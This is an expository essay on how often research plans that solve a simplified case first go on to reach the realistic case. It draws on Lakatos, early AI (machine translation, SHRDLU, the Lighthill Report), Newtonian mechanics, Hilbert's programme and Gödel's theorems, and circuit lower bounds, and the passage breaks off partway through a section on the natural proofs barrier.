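# How often research plans that solve a simplified case first reach the realistic case

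## What a staged research plan is and how to score one

A staged research plan is a plan to solve a simplified case of a problem first and then extend the solution to the case that matters. Physicists often work this way. Researchers in formal methods, who use mathematics to prove that computer systems meet stated requirements, usually start with small programs. Machine learning theorists analyse networks simple enough to describe with exact equations, and hope to extend their results to the networks that engineers train. Several agendas in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, also start with a theory or a small model and aim to extend the results to advanced systems later.

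The base case, or toy case, is the simplified problem that the researchers solve first. The realistic case is the problem they stated at the start as the plan's goal. The generalization step is the work that should lead from the base case to the realistic case.

Suppose a cook who has promised stew to two hundred wedding guests first makes it for four. The stew for four is the base case, and the wedding is the realistic case. Multiplying the ingredients by fifty is the trivial part of the generalization step. The rest is harder because a very large pot heats slowly, the kitchen has a limited number of burners, and all the plates must go out within the same half hour. The cook doesn't face any of these problems when making four portions, even if the stew turns out well.

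The philosopher of science Lakatos gave a well-known account of plans like this in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. He described scientists working through "a chain of ever more complicated models", with Newton as the main example. Newton first derived the inverse-square law for a single point-like planet and a fixed, point-like sun. A fixed sun violated his third law, so in the next model both bodies revolved around their common centre of gravity. He then modelled several planets attracted by the sun but not by one another, then balls instead of points, then spinning balls, then planets that disturb each other's orbits, and eventually planets that bulge. According to Lakatos, the mathematics of moving from points to balls delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade.

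Lakatos argued that Newton must have known the early versions were false and foresaw most of the difficulties that would force a change. He defined a "model" as a set of conditions that the researcher knows must be replaced, and more or less knows how to replace. We can use this definition to decide which plans to count as staged. The researchers must have named the realistic case they were aiming for and had some idea of how to reach it. This excludes physicists who study a simple system for its own sake, even if someone else later finds a use for their results.

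### The outcomes

Four outcomes cover the programmes that have run long enough to judge.

| Outcome | Did anyone solve the realistic case? | What happened | The wedding stew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over | Yes | The base-case method, extended, solved it | The cook adapts the recipe to large pots and feeds everyone |
| Reached by another route | Yes | A method that did not grow out of the base case did most of the work | A catering firm makes the stew by its own process |
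| Stalled | No | The base case is solved, and little has moved for a long time | The cook still makes a fine stew for four |
| Changed the question | No | The programme ended up answering a different question | The cook opens a small restaurant with tables for four |

Deciding whether a solution was "carried over" from the base case or "reached by another route" takes judgement, because successful methods usually draw on several sources. A reasonable test is whether the final solution would still have been available without the base-case work. If so, that work did not do what the plan said it would, though it may still have been useful by training the people who later succeeded or supplying the definitions they used.

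A note, "reversed answer", goes beside the outcome when the realistic case turns out to have the opposite answer to the base case. Suppose the cook wants to know whether making the stew is cheaper than buying it. It is cheaper for four people, but may not be for two hundred, when the cook has to rent equipment and hire help. The note is separate from the outcome because a method can extend to the realistic case and still give the opposite answer there. The programme would then have succeeded, but a reader who had trusted the base case for its conclusion would have been wrong.

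### Why "how often" depends on the scoring

The same set of research programmes can have different success rates depending on how they are scored. Suppose that of ten finished programmes, four carried the base-case method over to the realistic case, two reached the realistic case by another route, two stalled and two changed the question. The success rate is 40% if only the base-case method counts and 60% if any method does. A scorer might also argue for excluding the two programmes that changed the question, which would raise those rates to 50% and 75%.

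A funder deciding whether to pay for base-case work needs the 40% figure, because researchers might have found the other route without that work. Someone who only wants to know whether the realistic problem will be solved can use the 60% figure.

Researchers who study replication, meaning whether a repeat of a published study gives the same result, have met this difficulty in real data. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, applied thirteen methods of judging success to their replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the same project and noted that the field has no consensus on the best method. One common rule counts a replication as a success if both studies found a statistically significant effect in the same direction.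 Another counts it as a success if the original estimate falls inside the replication's 95% confidence interval. A small, noisy replication can easily fail the first rule and pass the second, because its wide interval can cover the original estimate even when its result is not statistically significant.

Small numbers add a further uncertainty, which no choice of definition removes. Suppose that one of the two programmes that took another route turns out, on a closer look, to have borrowed its key step from the base case. The strict count is now five in ten. A standard formula for proportions from small samples, the Wilson interval, puts the 95% interval at about 24% to 76%. When exactly half of $n$ programmes succeed, the interval extends on each side of 50% by

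$$\frac{1.96}{2\sqrt{n+1.96^2}}$$

which for $n = 10$ is 0.26, or 26 percentage points. To narrow it to ten points on each side, a scorer would need about 92 programmes. Even that is optimistic. The formula treats the programmes as independent draws with the same chance of success, whereas programmes in one field share methods, people and obstacles, so ten of them carry less information than ten separate trials would.

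### Three distortions in the record

The calculation above also assumes that the ten programmes are a fair sample, which is seldom true because people remember famous successes and forget abandoned plans. If historians wrote up all four of the programmes that carried over and only two of the other six, a reader would count four successes in six, or 67%, when the strict rate was 40%. Some plans are never published. According to Lakatos, Newton held back publication until his programme had made remarkable progress. If it had failed before then, there might be little record of it.

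A case's fame is also a poor guide to its relevance. Bolinska and Martin (2021) argued in *The tragedy of the canon* that philosophers of science collected their historical examples informally and somewhat haphazardly, and that cases often became standard for reasons that had little to do with how well they suited the question being studied.

Selective examples can also favour the pessimist. To refute scientific realism, here the view that theories succeed because they have identified real structures in the world, the philosopher Larry Laudan listed thirteen past theories, including theories of the aether, that had predicted well but described nothing real. McAllister (2018), in *Using History as Evidence in Philosophy of Science*, replied that the thirteen could all be outliers, perhaps picked for that reason, and that truth and success could still be strongly linked across the rest of history.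 The same objection applies to a list of failed toy models, which may also be outliers.

The second distortion comes from programmes that are still running. Statisticians call an observation censored when the study ends before the outcome is known. Suppose the two stalled programmes in the example are only five years old. Scoring them as failures leaves the strict rate at 40%, but it will be 60% if both eventually carry over. Leaving them out gives 50%, but this favours programmes with easy generalization steps, because those finish sooner than hard ones. An observer might well have scored Newton's programme as stalled during the long delay in getting from points to balls.

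A score of "stalled" should always include a date, because even a verdict reached after decades can be premature. In 1815 the chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, and blamed the many exceptions on impure samples. Chemists spent years purifying substances to test the idea, and by 1860 one of them, Jean Stas, had concluded that it had no foundation. Twentieth-century physicists then found that most elements are mixtures of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses, and that the masses of single isotopes are close to whole numbers.

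Restated goals distort scores more subtly. Lakatos observed that a scientist may end up not explaining what the work set out to explain. There is nothing wrong with that as science, but if a later account presents the programme's result as its original goal, a scorer who relies on that account will record "carried over" instead of "changed the question", even if nobody lied.

A famous story from optics shows how much a retelling can differ from the documents. In 1817 the French Academy of Sciences announced a prize competition on diffraction, the bending of light around edges. Augustin-Jean Fresnel entered with a wave theory. Siméon Denis Poisson, a sceptic on the committee, derived from it the seemingly absurd consequence that the shadow of a disc should have a bright spot at its centre. François Arago looked and found the spot, and in the textbook version the wave theory won. Bolinska and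 Martin recount that the philosopher John Worrall went back to the sources and found a different story. Fresnel had only one competitor, who was mediocre. The committee avoided the question of what light is in its prize citation, and the members who believed light was made of particles continued to believe so for some time. The committee had been most impressed by the theory's easy account of diffraction at a straight edge, which was already well known.

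The defence is to take the realistic case from the original paper or funding proposal and score against that. Replication researchers use a stricter version of this rule. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2026) fixed five criteria of success in advance, and the committees that decided which repeat experiments were valid could not see the results. Replication rates still ran from 20% to 44% depending on the criterion, so advance commitment does not produce a single true number, but it does stop anyone from choosing a criterion after seeing which one gives the most favourable result. Researchers tend to promise more at the start of a programme than they privately expect to achieve, so scoring them against those early statements will sometimes be harsh.

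### What chosen cases can show

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether selected episodes can support general conclusions. Pitt (2001) argues in *The Dilemma of Case Studies* that if a writer picks a case because it illustrates a thesis, the fit between the two proves little. If the writer starts from the case instead, Pitt objects that it can't support a general conclusion, because "it is unreasonable to generalize from one case or even two or three".

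Burian, in *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*, answered that good case studies do not attempt that kind of induction. Burian recommended grouping case studies, either by following one problem over time or by comparing how different laboratories and disciplines attacked it, to learn how scientists solved problems or failed to. One of Burian's examples is Jean Brachet, who from the late 1920s traced where DNA and RNA are found in cells and embryos, with almost no theory to guide the work. This example shows that important science can proceed without a hypothesis to test, but not how often it does.

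Others defend a modest amount of generalizing. In *Towards a Methodology for Integrated History and Philosophy of Science*, Scholl and Räz asked writers to state why they chose each case, so that readers can judge whether the choice was biased. They put more weight on hard cases, where a thesis is least likely to hold. For example, a self-driving car that copes with Beijing will probably cope with Zurich. A staged research plan relies on the opposite inference, from Zurich to Beijing. They also warned against treating big cases as typical, noting that Newton's way of working may have been quite unusual. This warning applies to Lakatos's chain of models.

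Schindler and Scholl (2020), in *Historical Case Studies*, compared historical cases to the fruit flies and mice that biologists study to learn about other animals. Biologists can extrapolate from these animals because species share ancestors, and research traditions have lines of descent too. The comparison gives us reasonable grounds to extrapolate from historical cases, but no guarantee. If it holds, we should learn more about the next project in neural network theory from an episode in that theory than from one in celestial mechanics. Bolinska and Martin had argued in an earlier paper, *Negotiating History*, that the biases critics find in historical cases also affect other ways of gaining knowledge.

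These defences hold up well for questions about how a generalization step works or where it tends to break, but less well for "how often", which is a question about a proportion. On that question, McAllister argues more convincingly that case studies are good at producing hypotheses, but testing a quantitative claim takes a count over a wide sample. McAllister's model is a study by David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond of "Planck's principle", the belief that young scientists accept new theories faster than old ones. They recorded the ages of 67 British scientists when Darwin published *The Origin of Species* in 1859 and when they first accepted evolution, if they did. Those who had accepted it by 1869 were on average 39.6 years old in 1859, while those who had not were 48.1. But age explained less than a tenth of the variation, and among those who accepted evolution, the older scientists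 had done so just as quickly, which anecdotes about individual scientists could not have revealed.

There appears to be no comparable count of staged research plans in physics, formal methods, program verification or the theory of machine learning. Scholl and Räz noted that historians and philosophers of science lack a suitable database of case studies from which to draw a random sample. The published counts with proper denominators track how often other kinds of early result come into use. To count staged plans, someone would have to list research programmes as they were proposed, before anyone knew which would become famous, and then follow all of them, including those that researchers dropped without saying so.

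## Arguments for and against expecting a first success to carry over

Without a count of how often staged plans reach the realistic case, their advocates and critics have had to rely on general arguments and a few well-known cases. Sceptics draw their examples mostly from early artificial intelligence, and optimists mostly from physics.

### The first step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist, thought that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his working time on machine translation. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers, many of whom had come to feel that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, called this feeling an understandable illusion. The researchers had solved many problems quickly,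 and an expert reader could often make sense of the output. But the solved problems were "just the simplest ones", and the few that remained were very hard.

Bar-Hillel's best-known example of a sentence that is hard for a machine to translate is "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. Readers know that this pen is a playpen because they know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are. A translation program would need a huge stock of such facts, and Bar-Hillel thought that trying to supply them was hopeless. He concluded that fully automatic translation of high quality was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

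Bar-Hillel later named the general mistake "the fallacy of the first step". Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) retells his argument that getting a computer to perform a new task badly is usually a far smaller advance than getting it from there to a correct performance. At a conference in 1967, he gave the example of a chess program that plays its first six or seven moves well, which is little evidence of how well it will play the rest of the game. The day before, the MIT researcher Seymour Papert had praised a strong new chess program by Richard Greenblatt, so Bar-Hillel added that he seemed to have been proved wrong. He then went to MIT and played against the program. It made good textbook moves until the tenth, when Bar-Hillel deliberately chose a move that no expert would recommend. The program computed for about a minute and a half,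 instead of the usual second or so, and blundered.

Bar-Hillel also described how a first step can replace the goal. At a 1965 meeting, Herbert Rubenstein of Harvard suggested that researchers choose sub-goals whose results they could add to the next one. According to Wayne State University's *Proceedings of the Conference on Computer-Related Semantic Analysis*, Bar-Hillel did not object, but said that people studying meaning had already chosen a sub-goal, synonymy, and many now felt that it was nearly the whole subject. He thought synonymy would not extend to the rest of meaning because it is symmetrical. If "couch" means the same as "sofa", "sofa" means the same as "couch". Much of meaning runs only one way, since everything scarlet is red but not everything red is scarlet. We can define synonymy as inclusion in both directions, but it is very hard, perhaps impossible, to derive one-way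 inclusion from synonymy.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the first step fallacy a standing objection to AI research. He compared the researchers to someone who climbs a hill and takes this as a sign that they will reach the sky if they keep going. Dreyfus (1992) argued that they were overlooking the common sense that intelligent behaviour needs, which adults get from having bodies, handling things skilfully and growing up in a culture. On this view, a program can do well in a narrow domain because its designers have chosen one where common sense isn't needed, so its success there gives no evidence about how to supply it.

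### SHRDLU and the blocks world

Around 1970, researchers at MIT were building programs for "micro-worlds", small artificial settings that could be described to a program completely. MIT's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* recommended a world of toy blocks, along with children's stories, as better suited than puzzles and games to the study of commonsense meaning. Dreyfus (1998) recalled in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* that the researchers hoped to reach human intelligence by building larger and larger worlds. The micro-worlds were therefore a staged research plan, with the blocks as the base case and ordinary language and common sense as the realistic case.

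The most admired of these programs was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his doctoral thesis. It simulated a robot arm that moved coloured blocks and pyramids on a table, and a user could type commands and questions to it in English. When the user told it to pick up a big red block, it first moved the green block on top to a free space. When the user told it to grasp "the pyramid" and there were three, it replied that it didn't understand which one the user meant. If a command contained the word "it", the program worked out what the word referred to and printed its interpretation. It could also answer questions about its earlier actions.

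SHRDLU combined a grammar, rules for meaning and a complete model of the table, and each part helped the others. If a sentence had two readings, the program could often use its model to prove that only one fitted the scene. This worked because the scene was small. "The pyramid" could refer to only three objects, and the program already contained every fact that might decide between them.

Adding objects and rules made this harder in two ways. One was arithmetical. If a program has to find which three of its $n$ stored facts together settle a question, the number of combinations it may have to try is

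$$\binom{n}{3}=\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6}$$

This comes to 161,700 with 100 facts and about 167 billion with 10,000, so having 100 times as many facts makes the search about a million times longer.

The other difficulty was that words mean more in ordinary conversation than they did in the blocks world. A SHRDLU user could say that he owned the blue pyramid, and the program could record this. But nobody in the blocks world buys, lends, inherits or steals anything, so ownership there could only be a record, however many blocks were added. To extend the word "own" to ordinary conversation, a programmer would have had to write down what people know about property, and much of that depends on what they know about promises, families and money.

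Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside AI, to survey the field. It published his survey, with replies from AI researchers and others, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill singled out one general cause for twenty-five years of disappointment, the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to group items of knowledge grows as more items are stored. He found that programs worked when, and only when, their programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem.

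Lighthill added a postscript on SHRDLU because Winograd's thesis had revived some researchers' optimism. He admired the work very much, but noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been "just sufficient to make slow conversation possible" about a table top. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent any extension to a much wider world. British universities and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade afterwards.

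The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that the work Lighthill condemned was basic research with its own aim, to find the general principles of intelligent behaviour, and that the applied work Lighthill favoured could hardly flourish without it. Dreyfus shared Lighthill's pessimism but thought his explanation weak. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that if the only obstacle is the growing number of combinations, someone may soon find rules of thumb that reduce it. The objection is fair, because Lighthill had shown only that one family of methods would need too much computation.

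Dreyfus dates the retreat from micro-worlds to between 1972 and 1977, when the best laboratories realized that the successes did not generalize and turned to representing everyday knowledge. Winograd eventually became a critic too, and wrote a book with Fernando Flores that he described to The Outline as a philosophical critique of the representational approach.

### Papert's reply and the later record

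Papert had answered Dreyfus before SHRDLU existed, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). The paper is often rude, but several of its arguments apply to anyone pessimistic about generalization steps. Papert wrote that Dreyfus kept treating the failure of one algorithm as proof that a problem was unsolvable. He also objected that Dreyfus ignored quantity. Even if the small computers of the 1950s could not do a task, it was still an open question whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity could.

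Papert also rejected the charge that AI was stagnating. He compared it to aviation, whose pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while their successors worked on specialized problems and could not have built an aeroplane alone. He argued that an outsider who judges a field by its finished machines will mistake this maturity for stagnation. He also argued that Dreyfus should be able to say where the boundary was if he thought AI was near one. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and then lost to Greenblatt's program.

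These arguments count against the claim that the last step is impossible, but not against the more modest claim that a first success is poor evidence for the last step. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus made both claims. The later record contradicts the first but is consistent with the second. Language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, can translate the sentence about the pen and discuss blocks, property and most other subjects, so Bar-Hillel was wrong about "altogether". But programmers did not achieve this by enlarging SHRDLU. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two early schools of AI, one that used logic and symbols and another that used statistics and modelled itself on the brain. SHRDLU belonged to the first, and language models descend from the second.

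We can therefore score both the blocks world and early machine translation as "reached by another route", since the learned models would almost certainly exist without either. Hardly anyone predicted this route. Communications of the ACM quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's earlier complaint that internet chatbots "are not AI", and remarks that such chatbots now define the field for the public. Lighthill's forecast was more accurate than most. He reported a general view, which proved correct, that highly generalized systems able to learn and to handle a large knowledge base would not arrive in the twentieth century.

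### Newton's corrections

The optimists' best case is Newton's sequence of models, from one planet and a fixed sun to planets that disturb one another. The plan worked because the sun is so heavy. Jupiter, the largest planet, has about a thousandth of its mass, so the pull of one planet on another is a small disturbance to an orbit that the sun mostly determines. Astronomers could write a planet's position as a series

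$$x(t)=x_0(t)+\varepsilon\,x_1(t)+\varepsilon^2x_2(t)+\dots$$

where $x_0$ is the solution for a planet alone with the sun, $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as that mass ratio, and the later terms are corrections. They never had to discard the base-case solution, because it is the first term.

Even this programme appeared to fail at one stage. The point of the Moon's orbit closest to the Earth takes about nine years to go all the way round. When mathematicians in the 1740s calculated the effect of the sun's pull on the Moon, they got about eighteen. In 1747 Alexis Clairaut proposed changing the law of gravity. Two years later he worked out the next term in the series, found that it was nearly as large as the first, and withdrew the proposal. Someone judging the programme in 1748 could reasonably have concluded that Newton's method could not explain the Moon's motion.

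Lakatos offered a test for telling a healthy programme from a failing one while such troubles continue. A programme is progressive if its changes predict new facts and observers confirm at least some of them. It is degenerating if the changes only account for facts already known. Newton's programme, scored here as "carried over", passes easily. For example, Clairaut and two colleagues computed how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay the comet that Edmond Halley had expected around 1758. They predicted that it would pass closest to the sun in April 1759, give or take a month, and it did so in March.

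The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's test cannot guide researchers unless it comes with a time limit, because a degenerating programme may always recover. Lakatos accepted that researchers may rationally stay with one if they admit the risk. His test is therefore more useful for describing a programme's condition than for deciding whether to fund it.

### Simplifications that come out, and some that can stay

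In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin gave the name "Galilean idealization" to the practice of simplifying a problem and then removing the simplifications one at a time. Galileo ignored air resistance to find the law of falling bodies, and later physicists added it back. McMullin argued that if the original model suggests how to remove the simplifications, and removing them improves the results, we have reason to think the model captured something real. We have much less reason to think so if each correction has to come from outside the model.

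Other simple models never need this treatment. Michael Weisberg, also a philosopher, distinguishes Galilean idealization from minimalist idealization, in which a scientist keeps only the core causes of a phenomenon and doesn't plan to restore the rest. Robert Batterman has studied striking examples, and the standard one is the Ising model of magnets. Another is a toy fluid in which particles hop between points on a hexagonal grid and collide according to a few simple rules. Real molecules don't move this way, yet the toy fluid's average flow obeys the same equations as water in a pipe.

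Some details still matter. If the particles hop on a square grid instead, the flow depends on its direction relative to the grid, unlike in water. Nobody could have known from the simplified model alone that the shape of the grid matters and the details of the molecules do not. Batterman argues that a minimal model needs a separate argument to show which details are irrelevant. In a staged research plan, that argument would be the generalization step.

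### Correction or difficulty

Whether we should expect a first success to carry over depends on what the researchers left out. If including it would change the solution only slightly, the answer to the simplified case is roughly right in the realistic case, and they can add the rest in stages. But if they left out what makes the problem hard, the simplified case was easy for that reason, and solving it brings them no closer to solving the hard part.

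The same omitted factor can be a small correction in one realistic case and the main influence in another. Air resistance slightly changes the fall of a lead ball dropped from a tower, but it explains most of how a feather falls. In our solar system, the pull between planets is a small correction to their orbits around the sun. With three stars of similar mass, no quantity is small enough to base a series of corrections on, and the two-body solution soon stops resembling their paths. A researcher therefore can't tell how much an omission will matter by studying the simplified case alone.

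Chess was on the optimists' side of this line. Lighthill described the programs of 1972 as looking a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a formula built from human expertise, and reported that masters beat them easily. Papert took 30 as a plausible average number of legal moves, which gives $30^6$, or 729 million, sequences of six moves. The number of sequences explodes in chess too, but the board never gets bigger and the rules are complete, so programs could search deeper with faster computers and better pruning. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with the same combination of search and scoring. The method carried over from amateur to champion chess, much as Papert's argument about capacity would suggest. A faster computer would not have extended SHRDLU in the same way, because somebody still had to write down the facts, a step that language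 models avoided by learning from text.

Papert's comparison with aviation gives a mixed result. He wrote that engineers were solving the problems of supersonic airliners and atomic aircraft. Concorde first flew the next year, but no aeroplane has flown on nuclear power, partly because the shielding needed to protect a crew is so heavy. A reactor on the ground can have as much concrete around it as it needs, so its designers could ignore weight, which was a large part of the difficulty in the air.

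Bar-Hillel's symmetry argument shows that researchers can sometimes find the difficulty in advance, by asking whether the base case contains the relation they will need later. More often they will have to put back a little of what they left out and see how much the old solution has to change. A small adjustment, as when Newton let the sun move, is a good sign. If each addition takes as much new handwork as the last, as Lighthill found with programs that depended on knowledge of one domain, the plan will probably struggle to reach the realistic case, even if every demonstration succeeds.

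Alignment researchers disagree along similar lines about whether to study problems in toy settings or in large models. Some want practice to be as close to the real task as possible, because work on large models builds practical know-how and because some workable solutions may depend on details of large models' behavior that a toy setting would lack. They accept that such experiments are slower and more expensive. Others reply that so much is going on in a large model that a good result does little to confirm the idea behind it. They would rather show the effect in a simple formal model first and then on real data. Two non-profits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), have their own reasons for starting with simple cases.

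The first group has the better argument when the difficulty might come from the model's size or training, since a toy setting removes both. The second group is right that researchers who can't tell why a method worked won't know whether to expect it to work again. For much of this research, the realistic case is an AI system more capable than the people supervising it. An experiment on a weaker model, even a large one, doesn't include that difference in capability, so its results also have to be extended to the realistic case.

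## Theorems that closed the route from the easy case

Researchers working on the blocks world and early machine translation discovered the obstacles by trying. In the two programmes below, mathematicians proved that the methods that had solved the base case could not achieve the generalization step. A proof that rules out a whole class of methods is called a barrier theorem. The first programme aimed to show that mathematics contains no contradictions, and the second that some problems are too hard for any fast algorithm.

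### Hilbert's programme

Around 1900 mathematicians found contradictions in the theory of sets. In the best known, found by Bertrand Russell, the set of all sets that don't contain themselves contains itself if and only if it doesn't. In ordinary logic any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including 0 = 1, so a single contradiction would make every proof in the system worthless.

In the early 1920s David Hilbert proposed to settle the matter for good by writing all of mathematics as formal axioms and rules, then proving that no sequence of permitted steps ends in 0 = 1. He required this proof to be finitary, meaning that it could use only reasoning about finite strings of symbols that someone could in principle write out and inspect. Critics such as L. E. J. Brouwer rejected much of the usual reasoning about infinite collections, but a finitary proof would rely on nothing they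 doubted.

Hilbert planned to prove the consistency of whole-number arithmetic first, then that of the real numbers and set theory. Wilhelm Ackermann in 1924 and John von Neumann in 1927 published consistency proofs that covered only a fragment of arithmetic, although Hilbert told a congress in Bologna in 1928 that they had proved arithmetic consistent. Arithmetic relies on induction, the rule that if 0 has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then all numbers have it. The proofs worked only for induction on properties that can be stated without the phrases "for every number" and "there is a number".

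In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger, a student in Warsaw, had a cleaner success with arithmetic that has addition but no multiplication. He showed how to remove "there is" from any statement. For example, "there is an $x$ such that $x+x=y$" becomes "$y$ is divisible by 2". Enough of these replacements leave only claims like "7 is divisible by 2", which anyone can check by calculation. Presburger used this method to prove that this arithmetic is consistent and complete (its axioms prove or refute every statement), and that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a given statement is provable or refutable. Thoralf Skolem soon found that arithmetic with multiplication but no addition is just as manageable, but the realistic case needed both operations.

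### What Gödel proved

Kurt Gödel announced the first of two theorems at a meeting in Königsberg in September 1930 and published both in 1931. They apply to any system $T$ whose axioms can be listed mechanically and that includes ordinary arithmetic.

Formulas and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so Gödel could give each one a number, much as a computer stores text. The claim that one string is a proof of another then becomes a claim about two numbers, which $T$ can express. Expressing it requires both addition and multiplication. Formulas with addition alone can define only sets of numbers that eventually repeat at regular intervals, like the even numbers, and the numbers assigned to proofs follow no such pattern.

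Gödel then constructed a sentence $G$ that is true exactly when no number encodes a proof of $G$ in $T$. If $T$ proved $G$, some number would encode that proof, and a calculation inside $T$ would confirm it, so $T$ would also prove that $G$ has a proof. That is the negation of $G$, so $T$ would be inconsistent. So if $T$ is consistent, it doesn't prove $G$, which means $G$ is true. $T$ can't refute $G$ either, under a slightly stronger assumption that J. Barkley Rosser removed in 1936.

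The second theorem comes from noticing that this argument is itself elementary arithmetic. A mathematician can write it out as a proof inside $T$, which gives

$$T \vdash \mathrm{Con}(T)\rightarrow G$$

Here $\vdash$ means "proves" and $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ is the sentence stating that $T$ is consistent. If $T$ also proved $\mathrm{Con}(T)$, it would prove $G$, which a consistent $T$ can't do. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency.

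All the finitary arguments that Hilbert's group had used can be carried out in ordinary arithmetic. If arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, arguments of that kind cannot prove it either, let alone the consistency of set theory. Von Neumann, who had worked out the second theorem independently after hearing about the first, thought at once that the programme was over. Gödel was more cautious in 1931 and allowed that there might be finitary proofs that cannot be expressed in any formal system of this sort. Hilbert never conceded, but nobody has produced such a proof.

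### Gentzen's proof and the new question

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen did prove that arithmetic is consistent, by assuming one thing that arithmetic can't prove. He assumed that every countdown through the ordinals, which extend counting past the whole numbers, must end. A simple example is a game that starts with two whole numbers, say 3 and 5. Each move must either lower the second number or lower the first and replace the second with any number, however large. The game always ends because the first number can fall only three times, although nobody can say beforehand how many moves it will take.

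Gentzen attached an ordinal to every proof in arithmetic and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would make the ordinals decrease forever, which is impossible, so there is no proof of a contradiction. The ordinals required go up to $\varepsilon_0$, the limit of the sequence $\omega,\ \omega^\omega,\ \omega^{\omega^\omega},\dots$, where $\omega$ is the first ordinal after all the whole numbers. Gentzen thought that counting down from below $\varepsilon_0$ was still finitary in spirit. Most logicians disagreed, and Alfred Tarski later said that the proof had made the consistency of arithmetic at most slightly more evident to him.

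Logicians who followed Gentzen asked how strong an assumption each theory needs, instead of seeking a proof from assumptions that nobody doubts. They now measure many theories by the size of the ordinal needed to prove them consistent. Hilbert's programme therefore scores as "changed the question", with 1936 as the date. It also gets the "reversed answer" note, since Presburger's arithmetic is complete and full arithmetic is not. A scorer relying on Hilbert's speech in Bologna would have recorded a success for arithmetic in 1928.

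Gödel's theorems show that Hilbert's goal can't be achieved in full, but they don't determine how much of it can be. Stephen Simpson argued in 1988 that a good deal of ordinary mathematics fits in systems that finitary reasoning can justify, at least for their simpler consequences.

### Circuits and P versus NP

The second programme concerns the P versus NP problem, which is still open. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026): find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way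 to find one that is much faster than trying all the groups. This problem, called Clique, is one of tens of thousands that are equivalent, because a fast algorithm for any of them would give one for every problem in NP.

Proving that P and NP differ requires showing that every possible fast algorithm fails. Around 1980 researchers hoped to do this with circuits, which are fixed networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that take $n$ bits and output one. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Any algorithm that takes $t$ steps has equivalent circuits with not many more than $t$ gates, one circuit for each input length. So if the NP problem Clique needs circuits larger than any polynomial, no polynomial-time algorithm solves it, and P ≠ NP. Proofs that a problem needs large circuits are called lower bounds.

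Circuits appealed to researchers because they are easy to simplify. One simplification is to limit depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, while letting each gate take any number of inputs. In 1981 Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved that circuits of fixed depth need more than polynomially many gates to compute parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1. Miklós Ajtai found the same result independently. By 1986 Andrew Yao and then Johan Håstad had raised the bound for depth $d$ to

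$$2^{\Omega\left(n^{1/(d-1)}\right)}$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times". At depth 2, an OR of ANDs for the parity of 30 bits needs $2^{29}$ AND gates, or about 537 million.

The proofs fix most of the inputs at random, in rounds. An AND gate outputs 0 as soon as one of its inputs is 0, and an OR gate outputs 1 as soon as one is 1, so after a few rounds a shallow circuit's output is constant. Parity still depends on every input that remains free, so the circuit cannot compute parity.

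The other simplification was to forbid NOT gates, which leaves monotone circuits. In 1985 Alexander Razborov proved that the size of monotone circuits for Clique must grow faster than any polynomial. Clique is one of the hardest problems in NP, so the only step left to the goal seemed to be extending the bound to circuits with NOT gates.

In both simplified cases, the difficulty came at least partly from the restriction on the circuits. Parity is easy for ordinary circuits, which need only about four gates per input. Razborov also proved that monotone circuits need more than polynomial size to decide whether a group of people can pair off so that everyone knows their partner, although a fast algorithm for this had existed since 1965. Progress on unrestricted circuits was so slow that, as late as 2022, the best lower bound for any explicitly described function was about $3.1n$ gates for $n$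 inputs.

### The natural proofs barrier

In 1994 Razborov and Steven Rudich explained why the methods had stopped working. They observed that a lower bound proof usually relies on a property of the hard function that no function with small circuits has. In the parity proofs, the property is roughly that fixing all but a certain number of its inputs never makes the function constant.

Razborov and Rudich found that in the known proofs for circuits with NOT gates, the property was also common and easy to check. A function chosen at random has a reasonable chance of having it, and a computer can check for it using the function's truth table, the list of its outputs on all $2^n$ inputs. For parity, there are at most $3^n$ ways to set each input to 0, set it to 1 or leave it free, and a computer can go through them in time polynomial in $2^n$. Razborov and Rudich called a proof based on such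 a property a natural proof.

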